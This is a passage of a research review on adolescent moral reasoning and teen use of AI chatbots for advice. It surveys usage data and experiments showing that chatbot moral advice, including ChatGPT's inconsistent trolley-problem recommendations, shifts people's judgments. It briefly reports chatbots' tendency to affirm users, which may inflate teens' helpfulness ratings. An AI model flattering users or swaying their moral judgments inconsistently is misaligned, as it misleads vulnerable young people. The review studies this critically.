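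Longitudinal evidence from adolescents is weaker still. Bäker (2023), in *Stability and cross-lagged relations among callous-unemotional traits, moral identity, moral emotion attribution*, followed German pupils, aged 10 to 17 at the start, for a year. The sample was small because Bäker could match only 130 of the 750 original participants to their later answers. Pupils rated how important it was to them to have moral traits such as compassion, which measured their moral identity, and reported how often they did things like lying, stealing or fighting. At the start, pupils with a stronger moral identity reported slightly fewer behaviour problems (a correlation of −0.19), but moral identity did not significantly predict behaviour problems a year later. The study doesn't refute Blasi, but it gives little support to the idea that a strong moral identity prevents behaviour problems in adolescents.

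### Telling the story of having hurt someone

For *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb and her colleagues asked 112 American children in four age groups about wrongs they had actually done. Each child told one story about being hurt by someone they knew well and another about a time when they did or said something and a friend "ended up feeling hurt by it". The researchers chose this indirect wording because children tend to describe their own wrongdoing that way. The interviewer gave no hints about what to include, and after each story asked whether the act had been okay and why.

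Preschoolers mostly described what somebody did. Older children also described what each person had wanted, thought and felt. The wrongs changed too, from hitting towards lies and broken trust. These are the figures for the stories in which the narrator had hurt someone:

| | Preschool (average age 4.8) | First grade (6.9) | Fifth grade (10.9) | Tenth grade (16.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the other child's feelings | 46% | 54% | 93% | 89% |
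| Mentioned their own intentions | 54% | 64% | 82% | 93% |
| Judged their act okay | 29% | 25% | 11% | 11% |
| Judged it partly okay, partly not | 11% | 21% | 18% | 46% |
| Judged it not okay | 61% | 54% | 71% | 43% |

Mixed judgments become more common with age. One narrator had told off a friend, William, for his constant complaining, and William was devastated. The narrator regretted upsetting him but thought the friendship would have ended if nobody had said anything. Tenth graders were the most likely to describe harm as necessary in this way. By about sixteen, many adolescents can recognize both that they hurt somebody and that they had a reason that still seems good to them. This resembles the coordination that Nucci and Turiel found at about the same age in stories about dropped money, except that here the adolescents are judging themselves.

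The same children were much harder on others: 85% condemned the act when it had hurt them, compared with 57% when they had done it. This could mean that older children have just become better at making excuses. Wainryb and Recchia, in *Emotion and the Moral Lives of Adolescents*, argue instead that adolescents who mention mitigating circumstances do not usually use them to make the harm acceptable. They draw on hundreds of accounts by 15- to 17-year-olds, but support this point with a handful of examples they picked themselves.

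The age comparison also has limits. Wainryb and colleagues compared different children at each age, and none of their groups covered ages 12 to 14, when adolescents judging the money story were most likely to side with the finder. Children were also told in the question that the friend felt hurt, which probably encouraged them to mention the friend's feelings.

The accounts from older adolescents still help show what people learn after doing something wrong. Linda had joined a new friend in making fun of her former best friend, Karen, to fit in. She later apologised and found out that Karen had cried all the time. Linda says she no longer makes fun of people. Another teenager felt bad about lying to a friend to keep him away from an outing, although the friend apparently never found out. Wainryb and Recchia conclude that guilt depends on what people think of their own motives and is not an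 automatic reaction to someone else's distress. Feeling guilty therefore already involves some moral judgment.

People can also misjudge their own acts until the person they hurt corrects them. Hope asked her best friend, in front of others, why he was wearing sunglasses indoors at night. She meant it as an ordinary question, but the next day he told her it had not been nice. When she apologised, he added that she sometimes says things without thinking, and she promised to watch out for that. Hope could hardly have learned this by reflecting alone, because she had not thought the remark would hurt him. If she had described the evening to an AI assistant that night, she might have left the remark out.

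How people account for a wrong also depends on whom they hurt. In *Two for flinching*, Recchia, Wainryb and Pasupathi asked 101 children and adolescents aged about 7, 11 and 16 to describe a time they hurt a friend and a time they hurt a younger sibling. The participants described hurting friends as unusual and hard to foresee. They described hurting siblings as typical, angry and provoked, yet they judged it more harshly and felt more remorse. The younger children paid more attention to their own side with siblings and to the other person's side with friends, and this difference shrank somewhat with age. Because a friend can end the relationship and a sibling cannot, each may give practice in a different kind of repair.

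### What parents add afterwards

Parents often help children make sense of having hurt someone. In one set of recordings, 101 mothers talked with their 7-, 11- or 16-year-old about a time the child had hurt a younger sibling and a time the child had hurt a friend. When the victim was a sibling, mothers stressed what the child had done wrong, how it had affected the sibling, what it showed the child about themselves and how to calm things down. When the victim was a friend, mothers tended to play down the child's responsibility and talk about how the quarrel might affect the friendship and how to make amends. One likely reason is that a mother is also the sibling's parent and has heard the sibling's side.

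In similar conversations among 105 Canadian mothers and their children, mothers more often evaluated what people had done and discussed whether anyone could have avoided the harm, while children talked more about what happened, why, and what followed. Children made excuses for themselves more often than their mothers did. Older children referred more than younger ones to their own and the other child's responsibility.

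Parents bring up matters that the child leaves out, and they know the child's habits and often the other people involved. But neither set of conversations shows whether children judged or behaved better as a result. And mothers may say different things to a sixteen-year-old because the sixteen-year-old already understands more. Parents can also take a child's side too readily, like the mothers who excused their children for hurting a friend.

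### Making rules and helping others

Kohlberg tried to give adolescents real decisions as well as dilemmas. In his "just community", pupils and teachers made the rules together, each with one vote, and dealt together with people who broke them. Crain describes a special high school group that Kohlberg and his colleagues set up this way. At first, when someone stole from a pupil, the others thought it was too bad for the victim. After a year, they treated theft as a problem for everyone, because it showed how far members trusted and cared about one another. The researchers took this to mean that the group's norms had moved from stage 2 to stage 3.

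Crain's account has no comparison group, but *The Relationship of Moral Atmosphere to Judgments of Responsibility* (Higgins, Power and Kohlberg, 1984) compared pupils in democratic alternative schools with pupils in ordinary high schools. When asked about problems from school life, pupils in the democratic schools more often said that they had a responsibility to help. This sense of responsibility is close to what Blasi thought was missing between judgment and action. But these pupils had volunteered for their schools, so they may have differed from the start, and pupils who say they are responsible may not act on it. Some of Kohlberg's associates also worried that urging pupils to think of themselves as a community might be a form of indoctrination.

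Researchers have studied community service far more widely. *The Role of Reflection in the Effects of Community Service* (van Goethem, van Hoof and colleagues, 2014) pooled 49 studies of 24,477 people aged 12 to 20 and found positive effects on academic, personal, social and civic outcomes. Nearly all the benefit came from programmes in which participants also reflected on their work. Service without reflection had a negligible effect, according to a summary on ScienceBlog. The Society for Research in Child Development (2014) reported that older adolescents, such as those in their last year of high school, benefited more.

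Celio (2011), a review of service learning, which links such work to school lessons, supports the same conclusion. It reports average gains of 0.27 to 0.43 standard deviations over control groups, with better results for programmes that included reflection or gave pupils a say.

These reviews offer only indirect evidence about moral judgment. Celio's five outcomes were attitudes to oneself, attitudes to school, civic engagement, social skills and academic performance. The evidence that reflection matters also comes largely from comparing different programmes, and those that make time for reflection may be better run in other ways. It is still plausible that responsibility helps adolescents most when they later have to think about what they did.

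### What an assistant leaves for the adolescent to do

Suppose an assistant advises the girl in the exam case to give her friend until Friday to own up, and to tell a teacher if the friend doesn't. She still has to choose whether to follow this plan, but if she does and the friendship ends, she can tell herself that the plan was the assistant's. Someone who has made a decision herself has more reason to ask where she went wrong, as Linda did. An assistant could leave more of the choice to her by describing the downsides of each option and asking which she is prepared to accept.

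Her friend may then demand to know why she told. If the girl adopted the assistant's verdict out of moral deference, she can repeat its reasons but may not be able to defend them when the friend objects. The assistant will not be there to help, and she is the one who could lose a friend. The pupil whom the school wrongly blamed may also ask why she waited until Friday. She owes both of them an answer, and an assistant could help her prepare in ways such as asking what each is likely to say.

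If she has done wrong, she also has to put it right. An assistant could write her a good apology, but she would learn less from it if she had not first worked out what she was apologising for. She would still have to deliver it and hear the reply, which is how Hope discovered her habit of speaking without thinking. If the assistant persuaded her that she had done nothing wrong, she might never apologise or hear that reply.

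An assistant might help adolescents most when they reflect on their own wrongs. Many have nobody who will listen patiently to the whole story, and an assistant could ask what the other person probably felt, or what the adolescent would do differently. But if a girl let a friend down, her mother might remember that she had done so before, and the friend could dispute her account. Nobody in these studies used an assistant, and most of the evidence is correlational or compares different age groups. It therefore remains unknown whether reflecting with an assistant would be as valuable as reflecting with people who were involved.

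## Do adolescents ask AI about right and wrong, and do they trust the answers?

Most American teenagers have used an AI chatbot, and a sizeable minority have asked one for personal advice. The surveys below cover broad categories, such as emotional support or relationship advice, which must include some moral questions. None included a question on whether teenagers ask chatbots what is right or who was in the wrong.

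### How many ask for advice

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025, which found that 64% used chatbots. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 57% had used one to look for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork, but only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

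Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, found a much higher figure among 3,466 Americans of the same ages. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, 60.2% had used a "conversational AI" chatbot, and 65.6% of those users gave advice or guidance as a reason for doing so.

These percentages have different denominators. Pew's 12% is a share of all teenagers, including those who have never used a chatbot, and would be about 19% of chatbot users. Hinduja and Patchin's 65.6% is a share of users and comes to about 39% of all teenagers. Their figure is more than three times Pew's whichever denominator is used.

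Wording may explain some of the remaining difference between the surveys. Pew asked about advice and emotional support together, so a teenager who had only asked how to word a message to a friend might have answered no. But Hinduja and Patchin also asked separately about emotional or mental health support, and 49.2% of their users, or about 30% of all teenagers, reported it. Their term "conversational AI" may have made respondents think of personal uses. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) uses the term as another name for AI companions, which companies present as friends rather than as tools. *Talking to machines* (2026), from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that companions and assistants are becoming less distinct and that teenagers may use either socially. Teenagers may also have found it easier to admit to private conversations in Hinduja and Patchin's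 survey, which was anonymous, than in Pew's, which recruited them through their parents.

Surveys about mental health disagree even more. In November 2025, a survey led by RAND, an American research organisation, found that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). The share was 13.1% a year earlier. The Washington Times (2026) describes this advice as help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A girl who is angry after a quarrel could therefore answer yes without thinking she has a mental health problem.

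In England, by contrast, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students used chatbots for this purpose. The English students were younger on average than RAND's respondents, and "support" may suggest something more serious than "advice". It is unclear how much of the gap comes from age, wording or country.

Surveys elsewhere used other categories and age ranges. *Youth perspectives survey 2025*, by the American child-protection organisation Thorn, included children as young as nine. Internet Matters, a British online safety group, surveyed 1,000 children, and Quartz's *Kids are turning to AI for friendship* reports that some asked AI for advice on anything from clothes to friendships. *Kids ask AI for answers almost as much as parents* (Williams, 2026) describes a survey of about 20,000 Italian students.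 The group that ran it questioned students it had met during the school year, so they may not be typical.

| Survey reported by | Country and ages | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% of all teenagers |
| Neuroscience News | US, 13–17 | Advice or guidance | 65.6% of users |
| Click2Houston | US, 12–21 | Mental health advice | 19.2% of all respondents |
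| Dolan | England, secondary school | Mental health support | 2.7% of all students |
| Thorn | US, 9–17 | Sensitive or personal topics | 29% of all minors |
| Quartz | UK, 9–17 | Advice, including on friendships | Nearly a quarter |
| Williams | Italy, 11–18 | Personal advice | 33.2% |

Between one in eight and two in five American teenagers have probably asked a chatbot for some kind of personal advice. The Pew and RAND surveys date from late 2025, when use was rising quickly, so the share may well be higher now.

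### Quarrels, crushes and moral questions

The closest measure of moral advice is a survey question about relationships. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France at the end of 2025. Among those who had asked for personal advice, 27% in the United States and Brazil, and 12% in France, frequently asked about relationships. Relationships were the least common of five topics, which included health and career plans.

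Two teenagers' comments show how much the category of relationship advice covers. A 14-year-old French boy had asked a chatbot about a disagreement with a friend, and it told him to talk to the friend. He may have wanted to know who was right, or only how to make peace. A 16-year-old Brazilian girl wanted good messages to send to a boy, so she had ChatGPT write her replies because she was too much in love to answer properly. A survey that counts requests for relationship advice cannot distinguish between these cases.

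It would also miss moral questions that teenagers classify as something else. The girl in the exam case might think she was asking about school, or just asking because she was upset. A better survey would ask how often in the past month respondents had asked a chatbot whether something they or someone else did was wrong. Most of these surveys count anyone who has ever asked, so they don't show how many teenagers seek moral advice from AI routinely.

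Among people in RAND's survey who sought mental health advice from AI, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily, according to the health-care journal AJMC (2026). Those groups are about 8% and 1% of all Americans aged 12 to 21. If moral questions follow a similar pattern, which nobody has checked, regular users are a small minority, though a large school would still have dozens of them.

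### Why they ask a chatbot

In a survey by the US-based Knight Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, 48% of high-school-aged chatbot users felt freer to speak to chatbots than to the people in their lives. Werdmuller (2026), who discusses the survey in *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives*, links this to a fear of conflict and of being judged. He calls this openness trust in his headline, but teenagers can speak freely to a chatbot without trusting its advice.

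Fear of judgment probably matters more for moral questions than for most others. A girl who asks a friend whether she has treated another friend badly has to admit what she did, and the friend may tell others. In the survey by Bickham and colleagues, about three quarters or more of the American and French teenagers described a chatbot they often used as nonjudgmental. Just under half of the Brazilians did, although they used chatbots the most, so being nonjudgmental is unlikely to be a chatbot's only attraction.

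Some adolescents ask AI because they have nobody else to ask. A 13-year-old boy in Brazil told researchers that he asked AI for help because his parents worked a lot and he had no friends. Among American teenagers who used chatbots daily, 57% said that talking to one made them feel less lonely, compared with 27% of less frequent users. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether lonely teenagers use chatbots more or whether teenagers who get comfort from chatbots come back more often.

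Thorn suggests that embarrassment or uncertainty may lead young people to turn to chatbots after an online sexual encounter, but acknowledges that it had not directly asked them why in its survey.

### Whether they still ask people

Most teenagers who ask a chatbot for advice also ask a person. In the United States and Brazil, over 70% of those who had asked a chatbot had also asked a parent or guardian about the same topic, and about two thirds had asked a friend. In France, 55% had asked a parent and 56% a friend. Dolan reports that nearly all the English students who used chatbots for mental health support also got help from friends, family or professionals.

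The RAND survey is compatible with this. HealthDay's *AI chatbots often used by teens for mental health advice* reports that 63.3% of those who sought such advice from a chatbot had not told anyone they had done so, but they may still have talked to a parent about the problem itself. The secrecy still matters if the chatbot's advice was bad, because nobody who knows the people involved gets a chance to correct it.

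In the Italian survey, 57% of students said they turned to AI when they had a question, almost as many as turned to their parents (58.6%). Students could name more than one source, and 90% named the internet, so this doesn't mean AI had replaced anyone. Among the British children, 15% said they would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person, though this preference doesn't show how they divide their time between the two.

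None of this shows whether teenagers talk to people less than they would without chatbots. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time, or ask some of them to stop using chatbots for advice. They would also need to know what teenagers' conversations with people were like. A girl who asks a classmate what to do may start the kind of argument that develops moral reasoning, but if she has already settled on a chatbot's answer, she may only tell the classmate what she has decided.

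### How far they trust the answers

Teenagers mostly think well of the advice they get. More than two thirds of those surveyed by Bickham and colleagues described a chatbot they used regularly as accurate or logical. Among those who had asked for advice, 59% in the United States and Brazil said it had helped them make a more informed decision, compared with 37% in France. Among those who acted on the advice, about 80% in the United States and Brazil and 58% in France thought it had improved the situation.

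In RAND's survey, 91.7% of those who had sought mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. According to AJMC, the researchers cautioned that this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm users. The same doubt applies to advice about quarrels. A girl who is told she did nothing wrong in a quarrel with a friend may well call the advice helpful, and may think the situation has improved because she feels better, even though nobody has asked the friend.

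Teenagers trust AI more for some tasks than for others. Pew asked them whether today's AI would do various jobs better or worse than people. For teaching a skill, 34% said better and 26% said worse. For hiring decisions, 15% said better and 47% said worse. Hiring involves judging people, so teenagers may have similar doubts about a chatbot's ability to decide who was at fault, but Pew didn't ask about that.

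Some also check what chatbots tell them. In the United States, 44% said they often compared a chatbot's information with other sources, as did 50% in Brazil and 26% in France. Comparing sources works for a date or a chemical formula, but the girl in the exam case can't look up whether she owes more to her friend or to the pupil the school is blaming. She can test a chatbot's answer only by thinking it through or talking to people, which takes more effort.

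The heaviest users report the most reliance. In the United States, 49% of daily users agreed that they felt the need to consult a chatbot before making decisions, compared with 18% of less frequent users. The figures were 53% and 30% in Brazil, and 33% and 18% in France. Given the share of American respondents who used chatbots daily, about three in ten recent users in that sample felt this need. The question didn't specify which decisions, so a teenager could agree while thinking only of what to wear or how to plan an essay.

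Tone may also affect how adolescents judge a reply. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 parent-adolescent pairs, with adolescents aged 11 to 15, two matched conversations in which a chatbot responded to an everyday social problem. The adolescents more often preferred the version in which the chatbot wrote in a relational style, more as a friend would. The conversations were supposedly someone else's, so the experiment cannot show whether the adolescents would have followed the friendlier chatbot's advice themselves.

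### A parent or ChatGPT

In an experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, published in September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues observed whether 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds chose to put a question to a parent or to ChatGPT. The parent waited in a nearby room with a phone, and ChatGPT spoke through an iPad. Only the source the child picked would answer. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

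The study used seven factual, seven personal and seven social questions. The factual questions were about things like the distance to the moon, and the personal ones were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The social ones were about how to interpret other people, for example someone who looks at you a lot but says nothing. The researchers scored each set from −7, if the child always chose the parent, to +7, if the child always chose ChatGPT.

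| | Factual | Social | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year-olds | 2.23 | 2.74 | −2.60 |
| Eight-year-olds | 2.09 | 2.83 | −4.26 |

A score of 2.8 means that a child chose ChatGPT for about five of the seven questions. The small difference between social and factual questions was not statistically significant. Children at both ages treated ChatGPT as likely to know the answers to both social questions, such as what a silent stare means, and factual ones, such as how far away the moon is.

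Overall, 82% of participants said the AI could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds. Yet only one of the 35 eight-year-olds said their parent knew more about things than the AI did. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

That child's distinction is harder to apply to moral questions. Whether a girl was unfair to her friend depends on what each of them did and on their history, which her mother may know but ChatGPT does not. It also depends on what fairness requires, which a child might consider general knowledge. The Uppsala children were not asked about right and wrong, so we can't tell which source they would have chosen.

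The children may also have given up little by this choice, since they could still ask their parent the same thing on the way home. They had just spent about five minutes getting to know ChatGPT, which had their name and interests, and its novelty may have appealed to them. All the children came from one academic city, and nobody asked them why they chose as they did. Even the older group was about three years younger than the youngest adolescents, and children can change a lot in that time.

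The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) reports that seven-year-olds already prefer smart devices to parents, teachers and friends as a source of facts. In *The Minds That Matter*, children chose between a "Mind" robot and a "Heart" robot. For factual questions, the odds of choosing the Mind robot rose by about 48% with each year of age, but for social questions, age made no significant difference. This suggests that children see knowing facts and understanding people as different abilities, though it does not show whether they would have preferred a person, because both options were robots.

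### Whether younger people are easier to lead

People who choose to ask a source may still reject its answer when it is wrong. Nautilus' *Should you get an AI nanny for your child* describes an experiment in which children aged seven to nine judged which of several lines matched another in length, and often went along with a group of robots that gave an obviously wrong answer. Adults who did the same task with robots did not conform. Another study found that robots could change children's judgments about whether it is all right to tease or hit other children.

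In the line experiment, children gave in to robots, but perhaps only because they did not want to stand out. A teenager who asks an assistant alone has no group to contradict, so if she accepts its answer, she is more likely than those children to believe it.

Studies of how people influence each other have included adolescents. Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan, in *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (2007), pooled questionnaires from more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30. Self-reported resistance to peer influence rose steadily between 14 and 18 and changed little before or after. Laura Knoll and colleagues, in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (2015), asked 563 people aged 8 to 59 to rate the risk of everyday situations. They then showed each person a rating supposedly from adults or teenagers and asked them to rate the situation again. People of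 all ages moved towards the rating they saw, and younger people moved further. Most age groups followed the adults more, but those aged 12 to 14 followed the teenagers more.

It is unclear how an AI assistant fits into this. Young adolescents may discount its views more than their friends' views if they think of it as an adult expert, but it may have more influence if it talks like a friend. Knoll and her colleagues asked about risk, which other people may know more about, so adopting someone else's estimate is often sensible.

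Adolescents also resist authority, particularly over matters they consider their own. In *Adolescents' and Parents' Conceptions of Parental Authority and Personal Autonomy* (1994), Judith Smetana and Pamela Asquith questioned American students in the sixth, eighth and tenth grades, roughly ages 11 to 16, and their parents. Both generations generally accepted that parents could make rules about moral and conventional matters. But the adolescents claimed more say over personal matters, and mixed ones such as friendships, than their parents would give them. This fits Nucci and Turiel's observation that early adolescents come to treat more matters as personal choices.

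The two findings are compatible, because adolescents can be open to influence and still object to being told what to do. Parents often give opinions on friendships uninvited, whereas an AI assistant usually gives one because the adolescent asked, and she can close the app if she doesn't like it. A fourteen-year-old might therefore reject her mother's view of a friend and accept the same view from ChatGPT. This is an inference, since neither Smetana and Asquith's study nor the studies of peer influence included an AI assistant.

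Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 27% trusted advice from AI companions, compared with 20% of 15- to 17-year-olds. The difference is small, and it could reflect experience with chatbots as well as maturity. These figures are also self-reported, and experiments that measure how far AI advice shifts a moral judgment have mostly tested adults.

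## Does AI advice change moral judgments, and is it the reasons that persuade?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others. The researchers then showed 1,851 American adults one reply each and asked for their own judgment of a dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Most people approve of switching the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

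The advice swayed both participants who knew it came from ChatGPT and those who thought it came from an unnamed moral adviser. In the bridge version, 63% of those ChatGPT advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those it advised not to. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made without it also differed according to the advice they had read, so many of them must have been wrong.

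The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both their adviser and its advice. People who remember advice have probably given it more thought, so the effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows how much judgments differed between people given opposite recommendations, not how far either recommendation moved them.

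### The same advice without its argument

ChatGPT's replies contained arguments as well as recommendations, and the arguments might have done the persuading. To find out, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, took one reply for the sacrifice and one against it, and made a second version of each by deleting everything except the recommendation. They analysed the answers of 1,269 American adults, with an average age of 44.5, who each read one version before judging the bridge dilemma. These are the shares who thought that pushing the stranger was right:

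| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

Deleting the argument made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice, whoever the adviser was. Participants did notice the arguments. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at an average of 3.95 when it came with an argument and 3.29 when it did not.

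Krügel and colleagues think that people find a moral dilemma uncomfortable, welcome any advice that gets them out of it, and then look for a justification, much as Haidt described. In support, they point out that people who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible than people who followed identically worded advice from the moral adviser. Those who followed ChatGPT thought it had less moral authority, so they may have justified their choice by giving more credit to what it said. But this comparison is between people who had chosen to follow one adviser or the other, and they may have differed in other ways. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, is more cautious and suggests only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

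The trolley problem is also a poor test of whether arguments matter, because anyone who has read the question already knows the main argument for pushing, that five lives count for more than one. Few people will ever face such a choice, either.

### A laptop promised to an uncle

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary problems. In one, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write four sentences of advice for each side. The advice for keeping the promise appealed to trust and integrity. The advice for selling online mentioned what the extra $100 could pay for and said the uncle would probably understand.

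They wanted to know whether people who take such advice defer to the adviser or are persuaded by its reasons. Someone who believes a physicist about an exotic state of matter is usually deferring, because they cannot check the claim. But when a friend points out that a heavy mountain bike would be slow on a flat, paved ride to work, the listener can see that this is a good reason even if the friend knows little about bikes. If people defer because they trust an adviser, a bad adviser should persuade them less. If the reasons persuade them, advice should be much less persuasive without them.

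The first of their three studies gave 189 British adults, with an average age of 42, six everyday dilemmas with advice attributed to either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". GPT-4o wrote all the advice. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, and those who read selfish advice answered about 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. The name of the adviser had no significant effect on their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

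A name is a weak signal of quality, so the second study gave 490 adults direct experience of a good or bad adviser. They first answered the laptop question or a similar one about a used car. They then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave sensible answers to half the participants and useless ones to the rest. The bad version told one participant, whose teammates were not doing their share, that daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant would help. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the good version's advice at 38 and the bad version's at −33. AdviceAI then appeared to give the advice from the first study, and everyone answered the original question again. The selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, and the altruistic advice had a smaller effect. Whether people had used the good or bad version made no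 significant difference to either effect.

This could mean that people judged the reasons for themselves and ignored their source. The third study tested this with 663 adults. AdviceAI gave everyone sensible answers at first and then always recommended the selfish option. One group read the original reasons for that option. Another read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, added to keep the length similar. A third read nonsensical reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

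The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and defer to it if it seems good enough. They had not predicted the backfire effect and advise caution about it.

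If the girl in the exam case behaved like these adults, she might accept an assistant's advice to keep quiet because nothing in the reply looked silly. She could read several good reasons and change her mind without being persuaded by any of them. She might not realise this, because participants who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink.

The evidence for deference is weaker than it looks, though. Based on the reported averages, judgments shifted by about 10 points when the recommendation came with good reasons and by 7 when it came with none. That difference could be chance, but the study may also have been too small to detect a small benefit from good reasons. No group answered the question twice without advice, so some of the shift may have come from being asked again.

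People may also have supplied the missing reasons themselves. The main reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, and the neutral summary included both prices. A reader who saw the bare recommendation might have reconsidered the prices and decided that $100 was worth disappointing an uncle. That reader would have changed their mind for a reason, although the chatbot never gave it. A better test would use a dilemma in which the best reason is hard to spot.

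In the first study, advice labelled as ChatGPT's had a clear effect on only three of the six dilemmas. The researchers chose two of those three, the laptop and the used car, for the later studies. Those studies therefore help explain how advice influences judgments when it has an effect, but they don't show how often that happens.

### Trusting an adviser less and following it anyway

Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and others in which participants rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a professional ethicist's. They also cite a 2025 study by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, which found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when the advice was identical. The two findings are compatible because people can rate an AI's advice more highly and still trust a human adviser more.

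Neither kind of rating shows how much the advice will influence someone. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) tested 1,925 people in two studies and found that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's. Its influence was unrelated to how much people trusted AI, but people who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced. Some decisions barely changed, particularly those based on negative emotions.

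In other experiments, people gave their own judgment before hearing from the AI. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 Japanese adults to judge both trolley dilemmas and then showed them a video of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite view. After the video, 32% changed sides in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma. Among the 56 younger adults, aged 19 to 28, the figures were 23% and 32%. Among the 74 older adults, aged 65 to 83, they were 39% and 41%, but the overall difference between the age groups was not quite statistically significant.

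People were more likely to change sides if they had found the dilemma difficult or, in the switch dilemma, if they had felt less confident. Neither trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who changed sides. In the bridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to change sides. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these participants may have used the AI's argument to save mental effort, a form of cognitive offloading. But few of the older adults had used a chatbot before, so they may have been impressed by its novelty. Nobody in the study heard the same arguments from a person, so the results do not show that AI is more persuasive than a person.

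Studies that did compare AI advice with human advice mostly found that the AI had no special power to persuade. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and human advice had similar effects on judgments about both life-and-death and everyday dilemmas. In one experiment, each participant received advice from both an AI and a person. When the two disagreed, participants relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not on who gave it. Many teenagers who ask a chatbot for advice also ask a parent about the same problem. If they behave like Wolff's participants, they will not side with a parent over the chatbot simply because the advice comes from a parent.

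Wolff also found that in the life-and-death dilemmas of the first experiment, advice to respect a rule against harm reliably swayed people, but advice to sacrifice someone for the greater good had little effect. In the bridge experiments, by contrast, most people approved of pushing a stranger to his death if they had read advice to do so. The size of the effect evidently depends on the dilemma.

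### Chatbots that stuck to one moral theory

Regular users receive much more advice than a single reply. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to repeated use. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One always reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other from which outcome would be best overall. In their first study, 124 adults with an average age of 32 judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, each participant discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, judging each dilemma after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again.

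Lyu and colleagues measured concern for outcomes with a method called process dissociation, because counting how often someone approves of a harmful act would give the same score to a person who thinks carefully about saving lives and one who doesn't mind hurting people. In ten of the study's dilemmas, the harm brings a larger benefit, so a rule against harm and a concern for outcomes conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both count against it. For example, breaking a stranger's arm might save several lives in one dilemma and a stranger's phone in another. Someone who refuses in both cases seems to be following a rule, while someone who would break the arm only to save lives is responding to the outcome.

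The method turns these answers into two scores:

Outcome score = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

Rule score = share of harms rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − outcome score)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten harms with small benefits and six of the ten with large ones. Their outcome score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Under the method's assumptions, this means outcomes decide 30% of their answers. The rule score is calculated from the remaining 70%, so it is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86.

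The table gives the average scores in the study, on a scale where zero is the average across all three sessions.

| Chatbot and score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chatbot: rule score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
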